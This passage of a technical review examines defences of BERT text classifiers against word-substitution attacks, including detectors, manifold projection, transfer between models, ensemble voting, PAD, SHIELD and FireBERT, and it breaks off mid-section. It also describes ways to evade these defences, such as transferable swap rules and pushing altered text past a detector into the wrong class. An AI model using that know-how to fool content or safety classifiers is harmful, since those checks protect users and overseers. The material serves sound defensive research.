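| IMDB | TextFooler | 76.9% | 87.1% | 97.7% |
| IMDB | Strict TextFooler | 67.9% | 78.4% | 98.7% |
| IMDB | PWWS | 71.7% | 90.8% | 95.2% |
| IMDB | BAE | 67.3% | 70.9% | 96.9% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 91.0% | 84.2% | 96.9% |
| AG News | Strict TextFooler | 73.3% | 71.9% | 97.5% |
| AG News | PWWS | 89.5% | 90.8% | 95.4% |
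| AG News | BAE | 73.0% | 71.3% | 96.9% |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 73.1% | 73.6% | 87.7% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 73.4% | 86.7% | 86.6% |
| SST-2 | BAE | 67.0% | 60.3% | 81.0% |

Adversarial texts are less probable than natural ones on average, but the two groups overlap a great deal. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of natural IMDB reviews, GPT-2 detects 48.7% of TextFooler's texts and only 24.5% of the strict variant's. Real reviews vary so much in style that an altered review can be less probable than its original and still be ordinary among reviews.

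The detector in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) masks one word at a time, uses RoBERTa to predict three words for the gap, and runs the classifier on each completed text. The score is the share of these texts that keep the original label. A 43-word news item gives 129 texts, and if 120 of them keep the label, the score is 0.93. Natural texts usually score close to 1, and adversarial texts score lower.

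The detector was tested on equal numbers of natural and adversarial texts. For TextFooler attacks on BERT, it correctly classified 98.3% of texts on AG News, 94.6% on IMDB and 90.1% on SST-2. For PWWS, it correctly classified 95.9% on AG News and 94.3% on IMDB. To explain these results, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the language model pulls unnatural texts back towards natural ones.

However, the score measures how easily a text's label changes, not how probable the text is. On AG News, Zhang and colleagues also tried leaving the gaps empty instead of filling them with the language model's suggestions, and the detector still sorted 96.1% of the texts correctly for TextFooler and 93.1% for PWWS. Most of the signal therefore comes from removing words. They suggest that TextFooler's texts are easy to detect because they lie close to the decision boundary. If they are right, the experiment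 shows that an adversarial text's wrong label is fragile, but gives little evidence about whether the text is improbable as language.

### The vectors inside BERT

Yoo and colleagues' own detector models where natural texts lie in BERT's final layer. They reduce each training text's vector from 768 numbers to 100, and estimate an average vector $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ for every class $k$, using roughly the most tightly grouped half of the data. The suspicion score for a text with vector $z$ grows with

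$$(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)$$

This is a squared distance that accounts for how much natural texts vary in each direction. If the texts' vectors have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a deviation of 1 is unremarkable in the first direction and extreme in the second.

This detector had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model tested. Its lead over GPT-2 is largest for strict TextFooler on IMDB, where its AUC is 98.7% and GPT-2's is 67.9%. Texts can therefore look fairly ordinary as language and still produce very unusual vectors in BERT. The detector did worse on SST-2, where it found 66.1% of TextFooler's texts at a false-alarm rate of 10%, compared with 96.6% on IMDB.

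Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, went further and tried to repair the vectors. They started from Tanay and Griffin's idea that natural data lie on a thin sheet, or manifold, but looked for the sheet among BERT's output vectors instead of the inputs.

Their defence first learns the distribution of natural texts' vectors. A generator network $G$ turns random numbers $z$ and a category code $c$ into artificial vectors, while a second network learns to distinguish these from the vectors of natural texts. Training improves both networks until the artificial vectors resemble the natural ones. The category code lets the generator produce several separate clusters.

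When a new text arrives, BERT computes its vector $t$, and another network picks the cluster $c_t$ that suits it best. The program then draws several random values of $z$, keeps the one whose artificial vector is closest to $t$, and passes that vector to the classification head in place of $t$:

$$\hat t = G(z^*, c_t), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{z}\,\lVert G(z,c_t)-t\rVert_2$$

Nguyen and Luu measured BERT's accuracy with and without this projection. The attacks could change up to 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB and Yelp.

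| Dataset | Projection | No attack | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | no | 94.4% | 39.2% | 27.9% | 39.0% |
| AG News | yes | 94.3% | 70.0% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| IMDB | no | 92.2% | 6.5% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| IMDB | yes | 92.2% | 38.7% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Yelp | no | 95.3% | 13.7% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Yelp | yes | 95.2% | 36.8% | 40.9% | 28.6% |

The projection greatly improves accuracy under attack and barely lowers ordinary accuracy. But on IMDB and Yelp, more than half of the answers are still wrong under every attack. If adversarial vectors simply lay off the sheet, next to the natural vectors of the correct class, the projection should restore nearly all of the lost accuracy. Part of the gain may also come from the random draws, which make the classifier's scores noisier and so harder for an attacker to search with.

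### Unusual vectors or undecided ones?

Substitution alone does not seem to produce unusual vectors. Nguyen and Luu measured the distance $\lVert t-\hat t\rVert_2$ for IMDB reviews, for versions altered by BERT-Attack, and for versions with the same share of words randomly swapped for synonyms. The random versions had nearly the same distances as the originals, while the adversarial versions had clearly larger ones. This held for BERT and the two other language models they tested.

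But random swaps usually don't change the predicted label, whereas every successful attack moves the vector across the decision boundary. Most attacks stop as soon as they cross it, so their vectors end up between the classes, where natural vectors are scarce. The distance could therefore result from being near the boundary rather than from anything specific to adversarial text. A better control would use natural reviews that are equally close to the boundary, or altered reviews that come close without crossing it. Yoo and colleagues excluded failed attacks from their main experiments, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations either.

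Another of Nguyen and Luu's experiments fits the explanation that adversarial vectors lie in the gaps between classes. When they replaced their generator with one that can't produce separate clusters, BERT's accuracy on IMDB under BERT-Attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3%. This fits because a generator that also fills the gaps between clusters would barely move a vector that lies in one.

Yoo and colleagues tested attacks that continue past the boundary, towards typical vectors of the wrong class. Against BERT on IMDB, their detector's AUC fell from 97.7% to 94.7% for TextFooler and from 95.2% to 92.4% for PWWS, while GPT-2's AUC rose by about two points for both attacks. The extra swaps made the language less natural but the vectors more typical. These changes are small, but an attacker who pushed the text all the way into the wrong class could evade the detector. The resulting texts had more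 grammatical errors and were less similar to the originals.

*ADDMU* (2022) focuses on such "far-boundary" examples and reports that earlier detectors perform poorly on them. Unusual vectors are therefore typical of attacks that stop early, and a text can fool BERT without them. The paper proposes a detector based on uncertainty in the model and in the data. The detector estimates model uncertainty by classifying the same text many times while randomly switching off some of the network's units, and measuring how much the probabilities vary.

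### What low probability implies for an ensemble

A model ensemble needs low transfer rates, which none of these measurements show. Suppose 5% of the possible versions of a review fool classifier A and 5% fool classifier B. If the two sets are unrelated, a version that fools A has a 5% chance of fooling B, and an ensemble would correct most mistakes. If the two sets are identical, the chance is 100% and the ensemble would correct none. Random swaps would fool each classifier 5% of the time in both cases.

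Improbable wording is, if anything, a bad sign for an ensemble, because members trained on the same texts all had too few examples of the same words. Unusual vectors are specific to one classifier, because each fine-tuned BERT computes its own vectors. A text whose vector lies between two classes in one classifier may lie well inside either the correct or the wrong class in another.

Whether an input ensemble corrects an adversarial text depends on how the model classifies the texts near it, not those near the original. Random swaps seldom cause the model to misclassify a review it had classified correctly, but this does not show that they usually correct an adversarial one. Zhang and colleagues' results are encouraging, since changing single words often changed the labels of adversarial texts. But they tested only news and film reviews, and the attacks were not optimised to evade the detector.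 For entailment, Mein and colleagues' remark about pairs that get stuck on "neutral" suggests that the model will often misclassify the altered copies in the same way.

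## Transfer between models and ensembles of separately trained classifiers

Transfer rates on text range from below 10% to about 70%, depending on the task, the attack and the two models, so the benefit of a model ensemble depends heavily on which classifiers it combines.

### Transfer among 63 classifiers

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, trained 63 classifiers on MR and on AG News. Sixty were convolutional or recurrent networks that differed in depth, initial word vectors and tokenisation (words, characters or both). The other three were BERT and its variants RoBERTa and ALBERT, which split words into fragments.

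The researchers attacked each classifier with PWWS and with the genetic attack. They then ran 500 texts that had fooled that classifier, unchanged, through the other classifiers. The table gives the average transfer rates for PWWS on AG News.

| Made to fool | LSTM | Two-directional LSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Two-directional LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
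| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Texts made against the BERT family fool the older networks about 35% of the time, while texts made against the older networks fool the BERT family only 17% to 19% of the time (last column). This range overstates the transfer, because it includes texts that the BERT models would have mislabelled even unaltered. In Jin and colleagues' tests, BERT mislabelled about 6% of unaltered AG News items.

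The 39.6% figure is the most relevant to an ensemble of BERT classifiers, but it averages over three models with different pre-training. Copies fine-tuned from one pre-trained BERT may well share more mistakes. Among the older networks, copies that differed only in random seed had high transfer rates, such as 69% for one convolutional network and 54% for one recurrent network.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT-type models resist outside attacks because they spread their attention over more words. In their example, a news item that begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings", most of the other models relied mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP". Replacing "Storage" with "depot" lowered the log-probability of the correct topic by 6.38 in one word-based network, but hardly changed it in the BERT family. This is only one example, and the explanation doesn't account for the 39.6% within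 the family.

The researchers compared each transfer rate with the rate between two copies of the target model differing only in random seed, to find which differences between models matter most. Under the PWWS attack, a different tokenisation lowered transfer by about 29 percentage points on both AG News and MR. A different architecture lowered it by 20 points on AG News and 15 on MR, while different word vectors or depth had smaller effects. An ensemble that mixes character-based and word-based models should therefore have more varied weaknesses than several copies of BERT.

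The genetic attack gives less reason for optimism, because none of these differences lowered its transfer rate by more than 5 points on average. Its texts may have fooled other designs almost as often as they fooled retrained copies, or they may have rarely fooled either.

### Film reviews and entailment

Jin and colleagues ran a similar test with TextFooler on IMDB and SNLI. Their transfer table gives the second model's accuracy, so a high number means weak transfer. The last column below adds that model's accuracy on unaltered texts from their main experiment.

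| Data | Made to fool | Shown to | Accuracy on altered texts | Accuracy on unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | WordCNN | WordLSTM | 84.9% | 89.8% |
| IMDB | WordCNN | BERT | 90.2% | 90.9% |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | WordCNN | 74.9% | 89.2% |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | BERT | 87.9% | 90.9% |
| IMDB | BERT | WordCNN | 84.1% | 89.2% |
| IMDB | BERT | WordLSTM | 85.1% | 89.8% |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM | 62.7% | 86.5% |
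| SNLI | InferSent | BERT | 67.7% | 89.4% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent | 49.4% | 84.3% |
| SNLI | ESIM | BERT | 59.3% | 89.4% |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent | 58.2% | 84.3% |
| SNLI | BERT | ESIM | 54.6% | 86.5% |

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the 84.9% and 90.2% as attack success rates and concludes that transferable attacks can defeat ensembles. The original table's caption and the accompanying text both describe the numbers as accuracy. If they were success rates, texts made against WordCNN would fool BERT 90.2% of the time, which is implausible because TextFooler's direct attack on BERT succeeded on only about 85% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly.

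Jin and colleagues write that texts made against BERT transfer best, but if the numbers are read as accuracies, this clearly holds in only one of the four possible comparisons, the one with ESIM as the target.

On IMDB, texts made against WordCNN had almost no effect on BERT, so an ensemble of the three sentiment classifiers would correct most pre-made adversarial reviews. On SNLI, the altered texts lowered the accuracy of the model they were not made against by 22 to 35 points. Transfer was therefore stronger on entailment than on sentiment. If nonlinearity prevented transfer, it should have been weaker, because entailment requires more nonlinearity.

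Some of the SNLI transfer may come from word swaps that changed the correct label, so that several models gave the right answer and were scored as wrong. But Jin and colleagues' judges disagreed on 15% of the altered pairs, which is too few to account for all of the transfer.

### Swaps that work on most models

Yuan and colleagues also looked for individual word swaps that harm many models at once. They averaged the logits of six classifiers, including RoBERTa but not BERT, and tried every allowed swap in the training texts. For a swap of $w$ for $c$ in texts with the correct label $y$, they computed

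$$h(y, w \to c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\Big[z_y(x) - z_y(x') + \sum_{k \neq y}\big(z_k(x') - z_k(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x'$ is the text $x$ after the swap, $z_k$ is the average logit for label $k$, and $N$ is the number of cases. The result is a list of rules, each with a single average effect that ignores the rest of the text. This is how a linear word-count model treats a swap. To attack a new text, a program applies the rules with the largest effects until it has changed 30% of the words, without ever querying the classifier.

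For comparison, the researchers made a second list of rules without any neural network, using only how strongly each word is associated with each label in the training data. The table gives attack success rates for both lists and for two live attacks.

| Data | Classifier | Rules from six models | Rules from word statistics | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | all 63 | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
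| AG News | BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| MR | all 63 | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| MR | BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

On AG News, the rules from six models fooled BERT as often as PWWS did, although PWWS made an average of 178 queries per text. This suggests that BERT shares some single-word effects with other classifiers. Even the rules from word statistics fooled BERT on 45.1% of MR texts. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a similar shared component for MNIST networks. Among the text classifiers, this component seems weaker in BERT than in the older LSTM and CNN, because the rules from six models succeeded against those two on about 75% of AG News items, more than twice the rate for BERT.

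The experiment had no control that replaced 30% of the words at random, so heavy rewriting alone may explain some of these successes. Some replacements are also poor, such as "brainy" for "brilliant" and "splendiferous" for "glorious" in the MR list.

A few texts fooled all 63 classifiers. In one, the rules turned "Nortel Networks Corp." into "Nortel Web Corp." and "senior executives" into "senior administrators". In another, "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush". A reader would still recognise the topics, but the new company name and title are hardly synonyms for the originals. The three published texts don't show how common such cases are.

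The rules also worked well on SNLI against three classifiers that had not been used to find them. They fooled ESIM on 72.4% of pairs, DecompAtt on 73.8%, and XLNet, a pre-trained transformer, on 68.4%. TextFooler's live attack achieved 72.9%, 75.8% and 67.7%, respectively. Although the rules assign each swap one fixed effect, they were about as effective against a transformer on entailment as a search tailored to each pair. As with TextFooler, some of the swaps may have changed the correct label.

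Ensembles can also help the attacker. Yuan and colleagues found that texts made to fool a few varied models together, using their averaged logits, transferred better to other models than texts made to fool a single model. The improvement levelled off at about six models. Adding a seventh member to a defence may therefore do little against a text that has already fooled six others.

### Voting on pre-made text

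Consider a task with two labels and an odd number $M$ of classifiers that vote. A text has fooled one member and fools each of the others independently with probability $p$. It wins the vote if it fools at least $(M-1)/2$ of them, which has probability

$$P = \sum_{j=(M-1)/2}^{M-1} \binom{M-1}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{M-1-j}$$

With three members and $p = 0.4$, an adversarial example that fools one member must also fool at least one of the other two, which happens with probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$.

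| Chance of fooling each other member | 3 members | 5 members | 11 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 for half of the texts, 0.1 for the rest | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

At a transfer rate of 0.1, roughly the rate on IMDB, even a small ensemble classifies most of the adversarial texts correctly. At 0.4, close to the rate within the BERT family on AG News, an ensemble of three still gets most of them wrong, and an ensemble of eleven gets over a third wrong. Above 0.5, adding members eventually makes the vote less accurate.

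The last row of the table shows the effect of correlated errors. The average transfer rate is also 0.4, but half the texts are likely to fool each member, for example because they contain rare words. Adding members makes the vote less reliable on these texts and more reliable on the rest, so the attack's success rate stays close to 0.5 however many members vote. With independent errors, it would fall towards zero. The average transfer rate is therefore not enough to predict how well a large ensemble will do, because it doesn't show whether the same texts fool every member.

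A live attacker can try more than one text. Suppose the attacker has five different texts that each fool one of the ensemble's eleven members, and each text has an independent 0.37 chance of also fooling the ensemble's vote. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 0.90.

### A live attack on averaged logits

For an ensemble that averages logits, the possible gain against a live attack has a simple limit. Let $D_m(c)$ be the damage that a change $c$ does to member $m$, meaning how far it reduces the correct label's lead over a given rival. The damage to the ensemble is the average of the $D_m(c)$. No change can harm a member more than that member's own worst change does. It follows that

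$$\max_c \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_m(c) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_c D_m(c)$$

The two sides are equal only if a single change is the worst for every member. This holds for both linear and nonlinear models, and $c$ can be any combination of swaps the rules allow.

Suppose two models each score the correct label 0.8 above the next-highest label. One candidate word reduces the first model's lead by 1.0 and the second's by 0.2, and another word does the reverse. An attacker can flip either model's label on its own by using the word that reduces its lead by 1.0. Against the ensemble, either word reduces the average lead by only 0.6, so the correct label stays ahead by 0.2.

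The protection can disappear if the attacker can make more changes. If the two substitutes replace different words in the text and the swaps don't interact, making both reduces each model's lead by 1.2, so the ensemble's lead also falls by 1.2 and its label flips. Averaging therefore helps most when the attacker has to choose between changes that harm different members. An attacker who may alter 10% of a 215-word review faces fewer such choices than one who may change a single word of a hypothesis.

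The inequality compares the ensemble with its average member. If one model can lose at most 0.3 and the other at most 1.0, the ensemble may lose up to 0.65, which is more than the stronger model would lose alone. The inequality also applies to the worst possible change, which a search may not find, so a measured improvement can come from a failed search rather than a smaller worst-case loss.

### How much copies of BERT differ

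BERT classifiers that start from the same pre-trained weights can have similar accuracy on standard data but behave differently on other inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, and all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set. On pairs from HANS in which the hypothesis swaps the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

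The best copy therefore correctly classified 66.2% of the pairs, all of which the worst copy got wrong. Fine-tuning alone can evidently produce copies that disagree on unusual inputs, which a useful ensemble needs. But these pairs are not word-substitution attacks, and the range of accuracies doesn't measure how often a text made to fool one copy also fools another. If most copies rely on the same shortcut, their majority vote will rely on it too.

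### PAD and SHIELD

Training several full BERT classifiers takes a lot of compute, so some defences create variation within one model. *PAD* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a fine-tuned BERT, freezes its weights, and adds small trainable layers that change how the first attention layer computes its attention weights. Three sub-models, each with its own version of these layers, vote on the label. The added layers have 1.08% of the parameters needed to train three separate models.

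Ordinary training would make the sub-models similar, so PAD rewards them for attending to different words. For each token $l$, let the rows of a table $D_l$ be the sub-models' attention weights for that token, each scaled to length 1. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \det\big(D_l D_l^{\top}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $L$ the number of tokens and $\lambda = 0.1$. The determinant is the squared volume that the rows span. With two sub-models, it would be 0 if their attention patterns were identical, 0.36 if the cosine similarity between them were 0.8, and 1 if they had no overlap. In "I like this movie, it is really nice!", one sub-model might rely on "like" and another on "nice", so changing "like" would fool only the first.

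Yang and colleagues compared PAD with SHIELD, a 2022 defence by Le, Park and Lee. SHIELD replaces BERT's classification head with several heads and combines their outputs using partly random weights. All the heads receive the same vector from BERT, so a text whose vector lies deep in the wrong class can fool them all.

The tests used 500 items per dataset, and attacks could change up to a quarter of each text. Sentence similarity had to stay above 0.5, a fairly lenient limit. The table gives the accuracy of BERT-based systems after attack.

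| Data | Attack | BERT | SHIELD | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | TextFooler | 33.0% | 64.4% | 72.5% |
| MR | BERT-Attack | 26.4% | 40.2% | 73.0% |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 12.0% | 56.0% | 63.0% |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 9.0% | 27.0% | 57.0% |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 30.0% | 40.4% | 54.4% |
| SNLI | BERT-Attack | 19.0% | 24.8% | 42.6% |

These gains are large for such small additions, and PAD was as accurate as BERT on unaltered text. It is less clear whether the gains come from independent mistakes. TextFooler and BERT-Attack need scores to guide their search. If they received only the three votes, most single swaps would have produced no measurable change, making it hard to identify the important words. Yang and colleagues do not specify what the attacks received.

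Their other results fit this explanation. PAD also did well against DeepWordBug, which misspells the words that matter most to the classifier. It gained only 1.4 to 4.4 points over BERT against VIPER, which substitutes similar-looking characters, and SCPN, which rewrites the syntax of sentences. Neither of these attacks depends on a search guided by scores in the same way. Yang and colleagues instead attribute the small gains to VIPER and SCPN producing texts unlike anything in the training data, on which all the sub-models fail together. An attack adapted to the defence could help distinguish the two explanations.

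Increasing the sub-models from three to five raised after-attack accuracy by only about 2 points on average. This is less than the voting calculation predicts for independent members with low transfer rates, and suggests that the sub-models still share many mistakes. The study did not test a vote among three separately fine-tuned BERT classifiers, a comparison that would have shown whether PAD's diversity reward achieves more than retraining.

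### Five different transformers

Chai and colleagues combined five separate models (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT) to detect harmful posts. Their system also uses an input ensemble, in which a large language model rephrases each post several times. All five classifiers score every version, and the system averages the scores. The table gives attack success rates on PHEME, a collection of tweets labelled as rumours or non-rumours. TFAdjusted is a synonym-substitution attack, TREPAT rephrases parts of the text, and ExplainDrive mixes several kinds of change.

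| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 56.86% | 58.28% | 43.60% | 74.95% |
| BERT with rephrasings | 16.02% | 16.36% | 23.34% | 31.91% |
| Five classifiers with rephrasings | 12.08% | 15.22% | 14.95% | 19.68% |
| EnsSel | 17.07% | 15.96% | 24.43% | 21.86% |

When the system already uses rephrasings, the four extra classifiers lower the success rate of synonym substitution by about one percentage point and that of ExplainDrive by 12.

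EnsSel gives a better idea of what several models can do without rephrasings. It uses the same five classifiers and selects the least uncertain prediction. Attacks succeed far less often against it than against BERT alone. However, it doesn't average predictions or take a vote, and differences in training may account for some of the improvement.

Chai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the details of the detector, but in a second experiment they evaluated all defences on the same altered test set, which is closer to a test on pre-made text. The ExplainDrive attack succeeded on 13.16% of texts against a version of their system that also includes adversarial training. With only one of the five classifiers, the rate was 23.05% to 31.80%, depending on the classifier. With all five but fixed weights instead of learned ones, it was 14.80%, so most of the improvement came from having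 several models rather than from learning the weights.

They also derive a lower limit on the probability of a correct answer. Leaving out the rephrasings and assuming that each classifier's score has the same variance $\sigma^2$, it becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) \ge 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{M\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the distance between the average expected score and the decision threshold. If $\sigma = \delta$, five classifiers guarantee at least 0.8, and the guarantee approaches 1 as $M$ grows. But the formula adds up the variances without any terms for correlation. If every pair of classifiers has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2\big(\rho + (1-\rho)/M\big)$. With $\rho = 0.5$, five classifiers guarantee only 0.4, and no number of additional ones can raise the guarantee above 0.5.

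## FireBERT's test on entailment and sentiment

FireBERT consists of three defences. FuSE and FIVE are input ensembles, while FACT is a training method that produces a single classifier. Three students at UC Berkeley built them, described them in a preprint, and tested them against one attack, TextFooler.

### FuSE, FIVE and FACT

All three defences use a component called SWITCH to choose which words to disturb. SWITCH uses its own BERT classifier to compute a gradient for each word's embedding, and treats the words with the largest gradients as the most important. To rewrite a text, it replaces these words with random choices from their ten nearest neighbours of the same part of speech. In an example from Mein and colleagues, "this movie is truly fun" became "this photography is sincerely fun".

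FuSE classifies several rewrites of the text and combines the results. On MNLI, it replaced two words and used up to 14 rewrites. On IMDB, it replaced three words and used up to 12.

FIVE adds Gaussian noise to the embedding of the most important word instead of substituting words. It then classifies eight noisy copies of each input on MNLI and ten on IMDB.

FuSE and FIVE can use either voting or averaging. The students tuned the settings partly on texts from TextFooler and chose only settings that use averaging, so the published figures don't measure how well voting works.

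FACT uses the rewrites only for fine-tuning. For each training example, it adds as many as four rewrites, each with the original's label. The result is an ordinary BERT classifier that takes no more compute to run than any other.

SWITCH and TextFooler use the same word vectors to find neighbours, so the defences and the attack choose from much the same words. For the hypothesis "I need a way to add something extra", one rewrite was "i need a method to additions something additive", which contains "additive", the word TextFooler had used to fool BERT on that pair. FACT's success against TextFooler may therefore not extend to attacks that draw their substitutes from other sources.

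### Results on pre-made text

Mein and colleagues ran TextFooler against the BERT classifiers that Jin and colleagues had published, then tested other classifiers on the altered texts. They also fine-tuned a new, undefended BERT classifier for each task on ordinary data, mainly to check their code.

| Classifier | MNLI, unaltered | MNLI, altered | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
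| Original BERT | 84.3% | 2.9% | 90.6% | 0.2% |
| Retrained BERT | 83.3% | 50.1% | 90.5% | 82.7% |
| FIVE | 75.7% | 63.2% | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| FuSE | 72.5% | 59.1% | 51.8% | 77.8% |
| FACT | 82.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 87.2% |

On IMDB, the undefended retrained BERT was more accurate than both ensembles on the altered and unaltered reviews. On MNLI, FIVE improved on the original model by 60 points, and the retrained BERT alone accounts for 47 of them. Changing the model therefore gives most of the apparent gain without an ensemble.

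Mein and colleagues report that retraining helps, and conclude that TextFooler overfits to the model it attacks. But they calculate their main results relative to the original model. FIVE, for example, has a 62% lower error rate than the original on both tasks. Compared with the retrained BERT, it makes only 26% fewer errors on MNLI and more than twice as many on IMDB. FACT makes 60% fewer errors than the retrained BERT on MNLI and 26% fewer on IMDB.

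On IMDB, FuSE did no better than chance on ordinary reviews, yet correctly classified 77.8% of the altered ones. Replacing three words in a review of about 215 should rarely change its label, and in an earlier study, randomly swapping up to a fifth of the words lowered RoBERTa's score by only about six points. A programming error seems more likely than a real effect of the neighbouring words, in which case the 77.8% is unreliable too. Mein and colleagues do not explain the failure but call for more work on it.

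### Retraining as a control

In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran a cleaner version of the retraining test. They fine-tuned BERT, attacked it with TextFooler, then fine-tuned two more copies that differed only in random seed. They tested each new copy on the adversarial texts generated against the first model and also attacked it directly.

| Data | Classifier | Accuracy on pre-made text | Accuracy after live attack |
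|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | First BERT | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| IMDB | New seed 1 | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| IMDB | New seed 2 | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| SST-2 | First BERT | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| SST-2 | New seed 1 | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| SST-2 | New seed 2 | 45.8% | 3.0% |

Changing the seed protects BERT from most of the old adversarial reviews, but not from an attacker who searches again. Si and colleagues found the same pattern with RoBERTa, and with PWWS as the attack.

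These results also show how much the weaknesses of separately fine-tuned BERTs overlap. About a quarter of the altered IMDB reviews and just over half of the altered SST-2 sentences fooled a new copy. In Mein and colleagues' tests on MNLI, about half of the altered pairs made against either model fooled the other. In the MNIST experiment, where the networks also differed only in their seeds, images made against one network fooled the whole ensemble 87.9% of the time.

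That comparison favours BERT, but some of its apparent advantage may come from differences between the attacks. TextFooler stops once the label changes, as the 2013 search on images did, whereas the 2014 attack took a large step of fixed size.

### The live attack on MNLI

Mein and colleagues also let TextFooler search against the defended classifiers, using 1,000 MNLI pairs chosen by Jin and colleagues.

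| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 85.1% | 12.7% |
| FACT | 82.0% | 31.6% |
| FuSE | 49.9% | 27.6% |
| FuSE on FACT | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| FIVE | 77.7% | 46.3% |
| FIVE on FACT | 74.3% | 54.5% |

FIVE is much more impressive here than on pre-made text. It kept about 60% of its originally correct answers, compared with 15% for the original BERT. Adding FACT raised FIVE's figure to 73%, but the combination was almost 11 percentage points less accurate than the original BERT on unaltered pairs.

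There is no live result for the retrained BERT, but Si and colleagues' results suggest that retraining alone would not explain an improvement of this size. Mein and colleagues give no table of live results for IMDB, saying only that FACT did not make the attack harder there. They suspect that TextFooler has too many words to choose from in long reviews.

The FireBERT paper describes FuSE on FACT as an improvement on FACT alone because it scores 37.3% and FACT alone scores 31.6%. But with three labels, a classifier that always gave the same label would score about a third, with or without an attack. The combination's accuracy is close to that and did not fall under attack, probably because the combination was hardly responding to the text.

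The abstract's percentages are easy to misread because they are relative to the original model's accuracy on unaltered pairs, which was 84.3%. According to the abstract, FACT protects against 95% of pre-made adversarial samples. It classified 80.0% of them correctly, which is 95% of 84.3%. The "75% of benchmark performance" for pre-made text is FIVE's 63.2% divided by 84.3%, and the "65%" under active attack appears to be 54.5% divided by the same number.

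### Why noise should not help a linear model

Suppose the score is linear in the embedding $e$ of the most important word, so that $S(e) = w \cdot e + b$, where $b$ includes the contribution of all the other words. FIVE adds independent noise vectors $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_M$, each with an average of zero, and averages the scores:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(e+\xi_m) = S(e) + w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\xi_m\right)$$

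The last term has an expected value of zero, so with enough copies the noise cancels out and leaves the score that the attacker had already pushed across the boundary. Voting doesn't help either. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that, for a linear two-label classifier, taking the most likely label under Gaussian noise gives the same classifier.

FIVE's gain must therefore come from nonlinearity or from the randomness left by using only eight or ten copies. That randomness can correct some mistakes by luck, especially near the boundary, and can also mislead an attacker's search.

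In a linear model, the noise is as likely to push the score away from the correct label as towards it, so on average it can correct at most half of the texts that the model gets wrong. If FIVE was built around the original BERT, its results would be good evidence that that model is not linear in its embeddings. With a linear model, FIVE's expected accuracy on pre-made text would be at most about 51% on MNLI and 50% on IMDB, but it reached 63.2% and 62.0%.

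If FIVE was instead built around the retrained BERT, the limits are about 75% and 91%, and the results are compatible with a linear model. Mein and colleagues do not say which BERT they used.

This argument doesn't apply to FuSE because word substitutions are not zero-mean noise. Suppose a linear word-count model gives "fun" a weight of 1.2, and an attacker has replaced it with a word whose weight is 0.1. If the new word's neighbours have an average weight of 0.7, substituting them raises the average score by 0.6. FuSE can therefore help even if the classifier is linear.

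### Does the noise delete the word?

FIVE's noise had a standard deviation of 8.14 on MNLI and 2.3 on IMDB, which is very large compared with BERT's embeddings. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, found that the embeddings of the smaller BERT model's vocabulary have an average length of 1.41. Each embedding has 768 values, so a typical value is about 0.05. If the standard deviation applies to each value separately, as is usual, the noise is about 160 times as large as a typical value on MNLI and 45 times as large on IMDB.

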